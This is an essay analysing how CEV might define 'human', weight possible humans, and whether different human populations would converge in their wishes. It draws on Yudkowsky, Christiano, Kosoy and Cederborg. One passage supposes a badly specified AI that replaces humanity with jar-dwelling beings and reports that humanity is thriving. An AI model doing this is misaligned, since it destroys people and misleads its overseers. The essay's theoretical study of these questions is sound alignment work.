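Two unrelated people differ at roughly 0.1% of their DNA letters. Neanderthals differ from living people only a little more than that, while chimpanzees differ from us at somewhat over 1% of letters. A cut-off of 0.5% would therefore include Neanderthals and exclude chimpanzees. The imaginary child inherits half her DNA from a chimpanzee, so she differs from the reference genome at slightly more than 0.5% of letters and is narrowly excluded. A cut-off of 0.9% would include her and still exclude chimpanzees, and there is no genetic reason to prefer either figure.

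These figures compare only single letters in stretches of DNA that line up. If we also count the stretches that only one species has, the difference between humans and chimpanzees becomes several times as large. A cut-off therefore means little until the programmers choose how to count differences.

The genome rule works worse for possible humans than for living ones. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, so the rule allows 15 million differences. If these fell at random, about 225,000 would land in the roughly 1.5% of the genome that codes for proteins, or about 11 for each of our roughly 20,000 genes. Hardly any such genome could build a living body. Living people's genomes work because they come from ancestors who survived, but the rule doesn't require that. It also counts every difference equally, though a change to a single letter can cause a severe disease while thousands of others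 have no effect.

Even a healthy genome doesn't specify a mind. The same embryo could become a different person depending on the culture it grew up in, so the machine would have to choose an upbringing before there was anyone to consult.

### Ancestry

The descent rule includes the sister Szilard never had, because both her parents were human. It also includes people from cultures that never arose, if they descend from people who were alive 10,000 years ago. But it excludes the painters of the Lascaux caves, who lived well before that date.

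If the programmers move the date back far enough, they must decide whether Neanderthals were human. Suppose they choose 60,000 years ago and decide that Neanderthals were not. Humans and Neanderthals had children together, and those children would not count as human because only one parent did. Their descendants, down to the present, would be excluded for the same reason. People whose ancestry lies outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so this version of the rule would exclude most people now alive.

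The programmers could require only one human parent. The human–chimpanzee child would then count as human, and so would all her descendants, even if she and they had children only with chimpanzees. A descendant ten generations after the original human parent would get about a thousandth of its DNA from that person but would still count as human.

Some philosophers of biology, including David Hull, treat a species as a historical lineage, a branch of the family tree with a beginning and an end. On this view, an animal belongs to a species because it was born into that branch, whatever traits it has. If a creature exactly like a horse evolved on another planet, it would not be a horse.

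If descent determines who is human, then "human" doesn't pick out a region of mind design space, because two identical minds would occupy the same point in that space and yet only one of them could be human. Descendants can also become very different from their ancestors. Roughly 300,000 generations separate us from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, and every mother along the way belonged to the same species as her daughter. After as many generations in some possible future, our descendants might care only about sorting pebbles, and the descent rule would still count them as human.

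The lineage view defines "possible human" fairly clearly as someone who could have been born into our lineage. Szilard's sister belongs to a history that branches off from ours in 1898. A woman from a culture that never arose may belong to one that branches off thousands of years earlier. The programmers would have to decide how early a history may branch off and how long it may run before its people no longer count.

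The philosopher Richard Boyd described natural kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. No single property is essential, so the edited woman can be human without empathy. In humans, interbreeding and a shared pattern of growth help keep the cluster together. These mechanisms operate in populations, and nothing similar holds together the features of possible minds considered individually. Boyd's account therefore works better if the programmers consider whole populations that could have existed.

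### What an infant's mind leaves out

Yudkowsky noted that a machine that extrapolated only a six-month-old's mind might produce a super-infant instead of an adult, because only "genes and human parents" point a baby towards becoming human. He had the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might lack the moral and social complexity to want what others would call a rescue.

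The infant is a problem for any rule based only on a mind's present state. The organisation rule excludes her outright. The resemblance rule includes her if there are infants on the list, but the machine then has to extrapolate her, and her resemblance to other infants is no basis for extrapolating her into an adult. The machine has to find that basis in her genes or her parents, which the two biological rules use.

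Repairing the definition by counting any mind that could become an adult human mind would include far too much, because a superintelligence could presumably rebuild a young chimpanzee's brain until it worked like ours, or load a human upload onto an empty computer. The rule therefore has to cover only minds that would become adult human minds by growing up in the ordinary way, which for an infant means having a human body and a human upbringing. An upload of a six-month-old that copied only the current state of her brain would have neither, so whoever ran it would have to decide what it grew into.

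The rule has to consider a mind's past to include the dementia patient. She once had the organisation that adults share, so the rule could count any mind that has it, had it or would ordinarily develop it. Extrapolating her volition would still require choosing which earlier self to start from, since she may have wanted different things at 40 and at 70.

Both repairs define "human" in terms of a whole life. The infant, the adult she becomes and the old woman with dementia are three points in mind design space, and the old woman may be further from the adult than some non-human minds are. All three are human because of the path that connects them. A possible woman enters the base once if the programmers count lives, but she might enter it separately at every age if they count mind-states.

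Yudkowsky considered one such rule, under which humankind might define a range of acceptable starting states and require any mind outside it to grow until it was inside. A six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. He thought whether an adult could choose to become six again was a separate question. A machine using this rule would not have to call anyone non-human for being too young, but somebody would still have to decide which minds it should help to grow up.

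He didn't claim to know the right answer. People in the thirty-second century might live among minds far stranger than super-infants and think it wrong to interfere with an infant's choice. He objected to granting each person's own extrapolated wish partly because that would settle the question in advance, since nothing outside the infant would count unless her extrapolated wishes gave it weight. Programmers who define "human" by present mind-states would also settle it in advance, perhaps without noticing.

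### Human drives and humane values

People rely on a shared psychology whenever they explain what they want. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) summarised good behaviour by an AI partly as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he wrote this for other humans and did not expect a young AI to understand it. He said human readers can fill in the rest because they use their own internal complexity to make such judgements. Under the organisation rule, a mind counts as human if it has this shared psychology.

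Nobody has a complete list of the parts. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and he used a list of 245 to illustrate how much a machine with ten commandments would leave out. If the organisation rule required all 245 to fall within the normal range, 99% of people were normal on any one of them, and the drives varied independently, only 0.99²⁴⁵ of people, about 8.5%, would pass. If the rule allowed up to five exceptions, about 96% would pass, which still excludes some 300 million living people. This looser rule would also admit a mind with no love, compassion, empathy, sympathy or fairness, provided everything else was normal.

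The edited woman is therefore hard to exclude without also excluding some living people who feel very little empathy and whom CEV already counts. Yudkowsky used "human" for what we are and "humane" for what, "being human, we wish we were". He wanted extrapolation to take people from human to humane. If the programmers required empathy at the start, they would be choosing people who were already humane, as in his imaginary civilisation of the nice.

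The artificial mind is the reverse case, since it has humane values but no human ancestors, DNA or childhood. It differs from a machine that only understands what people value, which could predict that we would object to torture without objecting itself. Whether the artificial mind should count depends on why the programmers want to include possible humans. If they want evidence about what is good, its judgments might be as useful as anyone's, unless its values were copied from people already in the base. If they want to prevent manipulation, they should be wary of minds whose makers chose their values. If they think possible humans deserve a say, they need to explain why a being that cares about the same things for the same reasons would deserve a say less.

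*Dreams of Friendliness* gives the example of a badly specified AI that might kill off our species and replace it with sentient beings who don't mind being happy all day in a little jar. These beings might share many of our emotions, and if a loose definition of "human" included them, the AI could report that humanity was thriving.

The resemblance rule avoids listing essential drives, but it needs a measure of similarity. Opinions and manners would be a poor measure. Yudkowsky found the characters in some 1950s films stranger than most of the aliens in recent films, though the people who made the older films were as human as he was. Comparing bodies would exclude uploads, and comparing how minds work would again require deciding which parts of a mind matter.

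The list also has to stay fixed. If each mind that passes is added to the list, a newcomer only has to be within one unit of a mind already on it. Since there are no gaps between possible minds, a chain of a hundred minds can then reach a hundred units from the nearest known human, and a longer chain can reach any mind that small steps connect to ours.

### Specifying a person without defining "human"

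Some researchers have tried to specify particular people without using the word "human". One method records everything a woman sees, hears and does, and defines her as the shortest program that reproduces the record. A machine can then run the program to find out what she would do next.

Christiano (2011) warns in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if a short program can generate the whole universe, the shortest description of the woman may be that program plus her location in space and time. Suppose the laws and starting state of a deterministic universe take 1,000 bits. About 360 more bits are enough to single out any cubic millimetre at any second in the history of the observable universe. Describing her brain directly would take far more, since it has something like 100 trillion connections. The shortest program would therefore simulate the whole universe and read off what happens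 at her location. It would reproduce her past correctly without isolating anything about her, so the machine could not separate her from the simulation and work out what she would think after another fifty years of growing up.

A powerful agent could also run its own simulation of the woman. If the shortest program pointed to that simulation, the agent could decide what she appeared to say, much like the pebble-loving superintelligence that fills its simulations with impostors. Christiano considers changes to the simplicity measure that may help with individual problems, but none that seems to solve them all.

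The following year, Christiano (2012) proposed a complete goal for an AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find its goal without stating the goal itself. In Christiano's proposal, a machine would emulate a person in an imaginary environment, give her enormous resources and as much time as she needed, and adopt whatever values she eventually chose. He thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

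*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that this leaves the hard work to the uploads. It proposes instead to find out how humans make decisions, idealise that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to the AI. The first step belongs to cognitive neuroscience and the second to the theory of how an agent reflects on its own decisions. But finding "the" human decision procedure requires choosing whose brains to study and which differences to ignore, and the organisation rule has the same problem. Christiano can postpone that choice because the emulated person can consider who is human after the process starts, though her answer would then come from an extrapolation base of one person.

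*PreDCA* summarizes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for identifying people by their causal relation to the AI. The name stands for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance". A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The AI looks for its precursors, works out which of them is its user, and tries to achieve what that user wants.

It first has to recognise agents. Kosoy scores a program by how well it achieves a goal U compared with random behaviour:

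g = −log P

Here P is the chance that a randomly chosen policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) would achieve U at least as well. If one policy in 1,024 would do so, g is 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. She then subtracts K(U), the length of the shortest program that describes the goal. Without this penalty, a table would count as an excellent agent for the goal of being exactly that table. Describing that goal takes so many bits that the penalty should cancel the table's score.

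The user must be causally close to the AI when it starts, as a woman with her hands on the keyboard would be, and her score must fall in the range we would expect for humans. The AI serves her as she was at a moment before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants later.

The score works poorly as a definition of "human". A six-month-old or a person with severe dementia might fall below the range, while a Neanderthal or an artificial mind of ordinary intelligence could fall within it. This may not matter in a protocol that serves one user, because closeness to the keyboard is the main way of identifying that user. But if the machine served every human precursor, it might have to consider everyone who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids. Kosoy has suggested using a rough model of the human brain to help sort them, but without a concrete plan for building a good enough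 classifier.

Merely possible people, such as Szilard's sister, can't be precursors because they never had a chance to prevent an AI from existing. People whose births depend on what the AI does are not precursors either. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls her protocol the most promising direction she knows for solving alignment, though she grants that the theory behind it seems to conflict with the kind of preferences humans have. Even if the theory succeeds, it will find people by their traces in the actual world, and Christiano's method needs a record of somebody's behaviour, so neither can find a person who left no trace.

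### Asking existing humans

The reflection rule leaves the definition to people who have had time to think about it, because their first thoughts can be terrible. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified that federal law forced every state to accept that black people were people, which they regarded as the opinion of a few white people. A machine that had used the common opinion of 1800 might have left enslaved people out. The reflection rule would help only if those who denied that black people were people would have changed their minds on learning more.

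This rule also faces a circularity. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, so Yudkowsky considered requiring the machine to use only models that were not sentient. He worried that this restriction might stop the machine from predicting what people would decide about some moral questions, including which simulations are sentient. He had no solution in 2004. The restriction would matter even more if the base included all possible humans. If a faithful model of Szilard's sister would be a person, the machine could not consult her without bringing her into existence, and she would then no longer be merely possible.

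The reflection rule has to start with existing humans, because identifying all possible humans already requires a definition of "human". But the process could run in rounds, as Yudkowsky suggested for wisdom. Existing humans would choose a definition, the people who fit it would join them, and the enlarged group could reconsider it.

A simple model shows how far the group counted as human might expand. Suppose minds lie along a line and everyone regards any mind within one unit of their own as human. The living are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and any minds added are spread evenly over the new stretch.

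| Share who must agree | Length of the human stretch after each round | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| One in ten | 2.8, 4.2, 5.4 | 10 |

With a rule of one half, the edge moves from 1 to 1.5, because a mind at 1.5 is within one unit of half the living. It then stays there, since that mind is also within one unit of half the enlarged group. If one in ten is enough, newcomers at the edge keep admitting others until the stretch is ten times its original length. CEV is designed to find strong agreement without strong opposition, so in this model its boundary would stay fairly close to the living. The model leaves out that people's ideas of who is human may also change as they reflect.

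This order doesn't settle whose wishes the machine should act on. The programmers could ask the living for nothing but a definition of "human", then extrapolate everyone who fits it and let that larger base decide everything else. Similarly, a country's existing citizens could write the rules for citizenship, and everyone who qualified could then vote in the first election.

The living would know that a wide definition reduced their own influence. The programmers might ask them to ignore this, just as people in Arbital's version of CEV are asked to ignore the contributors' upcoming check when they are first extrapolated. But if people also forget what the definition is for, they may give the one a biologist would use, which doesn't settle whether an upload should have a vote. They would need to remember the definition's purpose while ignoring its effect on their influence.

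Using the genome, descent, organisation or resemblance rule instead would let the machine include possible humans from the start. These rules would still depend on living people for the reference genome, the healthy adults or the list of known people, but those people would not judge who is human. The programmers, who are also existing humans, would choose the rule and the cut-off. Some living people therefore have to define "human" before any possible humans can join the base. Under the reflection rule, everyone alive makes that decision, not only the programmers.

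## How much weight each possible human would get

Once the programmers have defined "human", they can count existing humans. There are about 8 billion, so an equal vote gives each person one eight-billionth of the total. Possible humans are harder to count, even with an agreed definition. The programmers need a measure, a rule that gives each possible human, or each group of them, a share of the total weight.

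The programmers first have to decide what counts as one possible person. Suppose one genome produces a woman whose character would be the same in any culture, while another produces a woman whose character would be different in each of a thousand cultures. The two women get equal weight if the programmers count genomes, but the second gets a thousand times as much as the first if they count the adults each could become.

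Equal shares are also impossible if there are infinitely many possible humans. Equal shares above zero, however small, would add up to more than the whole, and shares of zero would add up to zero. Nor can the programmers work down a list of possible humans and see what proportion want something, because the proportion can depend on the order of the list, and possible humans have no natural order. For example, if you list the whole numbers in their usual order, the proportion that are even approaches a half. If you instead list two odd numbers, then one even number, and so on (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4...), you still include every number exactly once, but the proportion approaches a third.

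### The number of possible genomes

The number of possible genomes of a limited length is finite but very large. The biologist Richard Dawkins said in a lecture that the people who could have been standing in his place outnumber the atoms in the universe, and ordinary genetic variation is enough to support this. At a site where two DNA letters are common, a child can inherit two copies of one letter, two of the other, or one of each. With 168 such sites there are 3¹⁶⁸ combinations, slightly more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and living people differ at millions of sites.

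The Tech Interactive's *Is there a finite number of ‘possible’ human beings?* (2005) gets a far larger number by allowing any letter at any position. With 25,000 genes of 300 letters each, which is short for a gene, there are (4³⁰⁰)²⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with about 4.5 million digits. This count includes genomes that would kill the embryo and genomes whose differences have no effect, and nobody knows how many to subtract. It also leaves out the DNA outside genes, though a change there lets some adults digest milk. Identical twins share a genome and are still two people, so there must be more possible humans than possible genomes.

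If every possible human counted equally, the 8 billion living people would have practically no weight. They would have a noticeable share only if the programmers chose a measure that gave them one.

### Four measures

The programmers might choose among these rules:

- Chance of birth: each possible person's weight is the probability that present conditions would produce that person.
- Even count: every workable human genome gets the same weight.
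- Simplicity: people whom a shorter computer program can describe get more weight.
- Closeness: weight falls as a possible person becomes less like the people who exist.

The birth measure covers culture as well as genes, because children are born to parents who will raise them in a particular place and way. People from cultures that never arose get almost no weight. A machine could sample from the measure by choosing a couple, picking an egg and a sperm at random, and simulating the child's upbringing. It would not need to calculate any particular child's probability, which is tiny. Through the shuffling of whole chromosomes alone, one couple could have 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, genetically different children.

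"Present conditions" needs a date, however, because the weights depend on it. Just before Szilard was conceived, the girl his mother might have had instead was about as likely as he was, but no couple alive today could have her. If the date is the day the machine starts, Dr. Evil can still change the weights by killing his opponents or spreading his book, since both affect who will be born next and how they will grow up. The fixed weights meant to stop him therefore have to be based on conditions at an earlier date.

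An even count over genomes leaves out culture, so the programmers would need a second measure for upbringings. They could assume every genome is raised in today's cultures, which would bring back part of the birth measure, or they could try to count all possible cultures, which is harder because cultures aren't spelled out in a fixed alphabet as genomes are. Sampling genomes is also difficult, because a random string of letters would almost never produce a living child. The machine could start from a healthy person's genome, change one letter at random, keep the change if the child would still be healthy, and repeat. This requires an excellent model of how DNA builds a body, and it would be hard to know when the machine had moved far enough from the starting genome.

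The people it found would be genetically unusual. Across 1,000 sites where 99% of living people have the same DNA letter, a typical living person has a rare letter at about 10. If all four letters were harmless and equally likely, a typical person would have a rare letter at about 750. These figures ignore the fact that everyone inherits two copies.

### Weighting people by simplicity

The usual way to measure simplicity is the universal prior. Each program that outputs a description of a person adds 2⁻ˡ to that person's weight, where l is the program's length in bits. A person whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than someone else's gets roughly 1,024 times as much weight.

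Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, listed four ways to apply this idea to observers at particular moments. He wanted the probability of being one observer rather than another. That is a different problem from sharing out votes, but it also needs a measure. Two of his options weight descriptions of observers directly. Another gives every observer the full weight of the world they live in. Dai rejected this option because of worlds that only count. A very short program can print 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and it will eventually print a number that encodes any given observer, so these worlds would swamp all the others.

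His remaining option divides each world's weight equally among its observers. He noted that this depends more on how "observer" is defined than direct weighting does. It would likewise depend more on how "human" is defined, because counting many borderline humans in one world would reduce everyone else's share there.

A full description of a woman includes her memories, and so her culture. But as Christiano warned, the shortest description may be the laws of the universe plus her location, and then her weight would depend on how easy she is to find. A brain with twice the volume takes about one bit fewer to locate, so it would get about twice the weight. Copying would also become worthwhile again. If Dr. Evil made a trillion uploads of himself, a program could find a mind like his in a trillion more places, so he would have raised his weight by altering history, even though the mathematical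 rule stayed the same.

No machine can calculate the universal prior exactly, since that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. A machine could run more programs for longer and keep raising its estimates, but there would be no way to tell how far they were from the true values. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. If switching languages changes the length of some descriptions by 100 bits, it can change their weights by a factor of about 10³⁰.

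### Weighting people by closeness

Weighting possible humans by their closeness to living people is easier to work with. The machine could scan a living woman, alter a few of her genes or memories, and extrapolate the volition of the resulting person. A genetically identical woman raised in a culture that never arose would get the same weight as the living woman if the programmers measured distance only by genes, but much less if they also included beliefs and customs.

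Each mind's weight has to fall quickly with distance, because there are far more minds at greater distances. In a space of 1,000 features, the number of minds at distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹. If each mind's weight halved with every unit of distance from one central person, most of the total weight would still lie around 1,400 units away. A mind that differs from that person by one unit on every feature is only about 32 units away.

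Closeness also depends on who is alive. If the machine adds up a possible person's closeness to every living person, Dr. Evil can increase the weight of minds like his by copying himself. If it uses only closeness to the nearest living person, near-identical copies make little difference, but he can still gain by killing or rewiring people.

### One genetic site

A simple example shows how much the measure can matter. Suppose the letter at one site in the genome determines whether a person wants A or B, even after extrapolation. One letter, which 90% of living people have, leads to A, and the other three lead to B. Real values don't depend on a single letter, and the example again ignores second copies.

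| Measure | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of birth | 90% | 10% |
| Even count over letters | 25% | 75% |
| Simplicity, with each letter written out in full | 25% | 75% |
| Simplicity, with shorter codes for common letters | 90% | 10% |
| Closeness, if a different letter halves the weight | 40% | 60% |
| Closeness, if a different letter cuts the weight to a tenth | 77% | 23% |

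Simplicity appears twice because the weight it gives depends on what the program already contains. Without statistics about living people, writing out any of the four DNA letters takes two bits, so all four get equal weight. A program that includes those statistics can encode a letter with frequency p in about −log₂ p bits. Since the weight is 2 to the power of minus the code length, that letter gets a weight of about p.

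An even count would also change sites where living people hardly differ. For most genes, nearly everybody has the same version, according to Edge's *The Nature of Normal Human Variety*. Suppose a shared human trait requires the common letter at each of ten sites, and that letter has a frequency of 90% at every site. If the sites vary independently, 35% of possible people have the trait under the birth measure, and about one in a million have it under the even count.

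A defender of the even count could reply that many of the other letters would be harmful, so the genomes containing them would not qualify. If two of the three letters for B killed the embryo, the even count would be 50 to 50. The result then depends on how healthy a genome has to be to qualify, which the programmers would also have to choose.

### The living as a sample

Under the birth measure, the machine may not need to model possible humans. If possible humans come from the same process that produced the living, the living are already a sample of them, as one commenter suggested in 2010.

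Statisticians have long discussed whether a whole population can be a sample. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, accepted that a census must be complete if its purpose is to count the people present on a certain date. For scientific generalisations and decisions, they wrote, "a census is only a sample", because it describes the past and people use it to draw conclusions about the future. Quillien (2015), in *Population finiteness is not a concern for null hypothesis significance testing*, similarly argues that a researcher with data on all 50 American states usually hasn't studied the whole population of interest.

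Alexander (2015) writes in *What's more general than a whole population?* that a margin of error makes no sense for a presidential election with full turnout, because the votes cast decide who becomes president. It may make sense for a registry of every case of a certain cancer in one country, if researchers want to learn about future patients. He found that only two of 13 whole-population studies that reported such statistics named the wider group the researchers had in mind.

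Whether sampling error matters for CEV depends on CEV's purpose. If the purpose is to let living people decide, their extrapolated wishes are the result, and there is no sampling error to correct. If living people serve as evidence of what humans in general would want, sampling error matters, and Alexander would add that the conclusion is reliable only to the extent that the sample is representative.

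Suppose 50% of possible humans would want A, and the n = 8 billion living humans are independent random draws from them. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's share and the true share, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about 0.0006 percentage points. That is about 45,000 people. Including possible humans would then add almost nothing, because they could change the result only if the living were almost exactly tied.

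But the living are not independent draws. They share a history, with the same religions, wars and inventions behind them. Survey statisticians allow for this kind of dependence with a formula for the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two people's answers. With a correlation of 0.01, 8 billion people give only about as much information as 100 independent people, and the standard error rises to 5 percentage points. Adding more people with the same history barely reduces the error, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

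The possible siblings of living people would therefore add little evidence, unlike people from other histories. If the machine could sample one person from each of 10,000 independent histories, the standard error would be half a percentage point, a tenth of the error from 8 billion people who share our history.

Nobody can measure the correlation, though, because we have only one history to observe. The correlation also depends on when the histories diverge. If they split in 1898, they share all the major religions, but if they split 10,000 years ago, they may share none. A machine would have to simulate the histories using what it had learned about people from our own, so its errors might be the same in all 10,000 simulations.

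### Rare minds

The sampling argument concerns the share of people who want A, and under majority rule a group of one in a billion hardly affects that share. But CEV might not use majority rule. The bargaining method that Arbital borrows from Bostrom lets a minority with strong wishes, such as vegans, protect what it cares about. Thomas Cederborg showed that this method also gives great power to people who want to hurt others.

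In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he assumes that every living person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. The delegates negotiate over what the AI should do as if a random draw will settle the vote, though no draw takes place. A few represent fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics, meaning everyone else, deserve the worst possible punishment. The bargaining then goes as follows:

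1. The fanatics' delegates must assume that even a few votes for the maximum punishment might win, so they plan to vote for it.
2. The heretics' delegates must make the same assumption, so they treat the maximum punishment as a real danger.
3. They offer to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics will do the same.
4. The fanatics accept, because they prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum.

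The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them for 10¹⁵ years. A reviewer of the post thought a smaller case would also have made the point, in which five people, one of them a sadist, choose between cake and spanking.

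In his 2023 concession, Yudkowsky named the problem "negative skew", meaning that the same resources can do far more harm than good. His example of the 1% follows a general rule. If a share s of the people want a hell h times as bad as the best outcome is good, a lottery to choose a dictator is worth (1 − s) − sh to everyone else, which is negative when h is greater than (1 − s)/s. For a group of 1%, the value is negative if the hell is more than 99 times as bad, and for a group of one in a million, if it is more than about a million times as bad. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cederborg points out that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade.

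A base of all possible humans could make this worse by including minds so rare that nobody alive has one. Suppose 0.1% of possible people want a hell twice as bad as the best outcome is good, and each further kind of fanatic is a tenth as common as the one before but wants a hell 20 times worse. Eight billion people would probably include the first seven kinds, and the lottery would be worth about 0.74 to everyone else. The ninth kind makes up one possible person in 100 billion, so probably nobody alive belongs to it. Including the eighth and ninth kinds lowers the lottery's value to about −0.02, and the fanatics can demand almost anything.

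This example uses the birth measure's weights, which keep rare minds rare, but an even count might make them common. If a person became a fanatic only by having a rare letter at each of five sites like the one in the table, fanatics would get 0.1⁵ of the weight (one part in 100,000) under the birth measure and 0.75⁵ (about 24%) under the even count.

The programmers could limit how strongly anyone's fears or wishes count. In the example with nine kinds of fanatic, treating no hell as more than 100 times as bad would raise the lottery's value to about 0.99. The limit would do little harm in bargaining over an imaginary lottery, but it would understate real horrors if the machine used it in other decisions. Cederborg warns that if the programmers instead dropped the lottery altogether, even a narrow majority could do anything it liked to everyone else.

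His own remedy is for the machine to count a preference about a particular person, say Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. Fanatics, living or merely possible, could then no longer threaten him. But if the base included all possible humans, the rule would also protect Joy, the happy person we could create. A wish not to create her is arguably a preference about her, and if she would not approve of counting it, nobody could vote against her existence. To avoid this, the programmers would have to give merely possible people a vote but deny them the protection.

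## Whether different sets of humans would want the same things

The definition of "human" and the choice of weights affect CEV's result only if possible humans would want different things from living ones. If every human would reach the same wishes after enough learning and reflection, any set of humans would give the same result. Programmers could then use the simplest one, the people who exist. They wouldn't need to worry about Dr. Evil making a trillion copies of himself, because the copies would end up wanting what everybody else wants.

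People who argue about whom to extrapolate sometimes forget that their arguments assume different humans would want different things, even after extrapolation. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed extrapolating only the AI's builders, as a safer choice that would still respect everyone else. Another replied that if the builders wanted much the same things as humanity, extrapolating only them could not be any safer. The same reply applies to anyone who prefers living people because outsiders might have alien wishes, or prefers all possible humans because nobody can manipulate them.

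### Which differences matter

If people's disagreements come from accidents in each person's life, such as which argument they hear first, the living are already a large enough sample of possible humans, and including the rest would hardly change the result. The choice of whom to include matters only if something affects the wishes of whole groups, and the sets being compared contain those groups in different proportions.

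| What extrapolated wishes depend on | Does including all possible humans change the result? |
|---|---|
| Only what all humans share | No |
| Accidents in each person's life | Hardly, because both bases contain the same mixture |
| Genes | Little if weights follow the chance of birth, perhaps a lot under an even count of genomes |
| Culture | Yes, if cultures that never arose get much weight |
| A history that all living people share | Yes, if people from other histories get much weight |

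In the last case, a wider base might lead the machine to do less. Suppose it acts on a wish only if at least 80% of the base share it, and 95% of living people want A. The wider base gives equal weight to 100 histories. In 40 of them 95% of people want A, but in the other 60 only 5% do. Support for A then falls to 41%, so the machine doesn't act on it. This prevents harm if living people want A because of a shared mistake. But if they want A because they love something that only their history produced, they lose something valuable, and nobody in the other histories benefits, because those people don't exist.

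### One design for every human

The main biological reason to expect agreement is that humans share a psychological design. Yudkowsky explains why they share it in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). An eye or an emotion needs many genes working together. If such a trait needed six genes and only 10% of people carried each one, a person would have one chance in a million of inheriting all six. The genes would almost never help anyone, so natural selection would not spread them.

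Selection has to build complicated designs one gene at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads to nearly everyone, and only then does a second gene that depends on it become useful. By the time dozens of genes are working together, almost everybody has them all. If only some people had such a design, sexual reproduction would shuffle its genes and break it up in their children. Yudkowsky allows one exception, that men and women may differ emotionally where selection pulls the sexes in opposite directions.

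Tooby and Cosmides had already defended this view in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) against the objection that everyone is genetically unique. They argue that inherited differences between people are mostly differences of degree in the parts of a shared design. Many of these differences may have evolved for reasons unrelated to personality. Parasites create selection pressure for biochemical variety among hosts, and the genes that provide this variety may affect the mind as a side effect.

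Yudkowsky also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals. People in every known culture tell stories, make promises and feel sexual jealousy. They show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions, though other expressions would presumably have worked just as well.

Some of his readers thought he had overstated the case. Some traits can be an advantage only while they are rare, as cheating may be when most people are honest, and selection can then keep several types of person in the population. One reader suspected that many rare personality types persist this way. Another noted that a gene can spread even if the gene it depends on is far from universal. If 20% of people carry the gene it depends on, it still has a fifth of its full advantage.

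Other critics reject the idea of a universal human nature. The philosopher Edouard Machery quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin, who calls it "a superstition", and David Hull, who asks why we must all be essentially the same to have human rights. CEV's programmers could likewise give everyone an equal vote without believing that everyone would use it in the same way.

The argument from shared design applies better to some possible humans than to others. Szilard's sister would have inherited the same design as her brother. So would people from histories that branched off 10,000 years ago, since a few hundred generations are probably too few to evolve a complicated new emotion that depends on many genes. But counting every workable genome equally includes people whose combinations of genes never went through selection, and traits that nearly all of us share can be rare in that count. The argument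 gives no reason to expect those people to resemble us closely.

### The same mind in a different culture

Even where the argument applies, it concerns the mechanisms of the mind, and people with the same mechanisms can want different things. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish between innate psychology, which they think is universal, and manifest psychology, which is how a person actually thinks and behaves. The same innate mechanisms produce different people when they receive different information. One of their examples is a female ant, whose diet determines whether she becomes a worker or a queen but cannot make her another species.

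An ordinary infant who grew up in a culture that never existed might similarly become an adult who wants things that nobody alive wants, though there would be limits to how strange she could become. We don't know those limits, because we have seen only the cultures that did exist. Yudkowsky told a reader who asked that his principle doesn't hold for ideas, since people can change many parts of an idea or an invention at once.

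Another reader doubted that a shared nature could settle moral disputes. If human nature ruled out a moral view, no human could hold it, so human nature must be compatible with both sides of any moral dispute between humans. This doesn't show that they would still disagree after extrapolation, since one side might have made a mistake. But we can't tell from their shared nature alone which side would change its mind.

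### Why extrapolated wishes might agree

In 2004, Yudkowsky gave several reasons why reflection would make people agree more. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, and these should disappear when everyone knows more. Others come from poor reasoning, which should improve when people think faster. Still others come from impulses that people would weaken if they could, or would not want the machine to take into account. He accepted, however, that humanity might turn out to want nothing in common.

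He also expected love to survive better than hatred when people's wishes are combined. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other have opposite wishes, which cancel out, and the same is true of Indians and Pakistanis. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. He compared these wishes to the photons in a laser, which reinforce one another.

If humanity were divided into ten equally large nations, a plan for one to dominate the rest could win at most 10% of the votes, and the other nine nations would oppose it. People who want everybody to live well could vote together across all ten. If a base of all possible humans contained a thousand such nations, the plan to dominate could win at most 0.1%, while people who love everyone could still vote together. In this respect, a wider base might produce more kindness than a narrow one. The advantage disappears if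 the hatred isn't tied to a nation, because people who want to punish heretics could find allies in many histories, just as people who love everyone could.

One defender of CEV predicts that extrapolating his brain alone would give the same final answer as extrapolating everybody's. He expects his extrapolated self to choose a procedure that takes everyone into account. A superintelligence could also satisfy his selfish desires with a tiny part of the universe's resources, leaving the rest for others.

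His prediction depends on him being generous enough to share control, not on everyone having the same values. He might be that generous even if most people are not. The prediction also leaves open whom he would share control with. If he handed it to all living people, the result would match Yudkowsky's base. It would match a base of all possible humans only if he, or the living people he handed control to, chose to include merely possible humans too.

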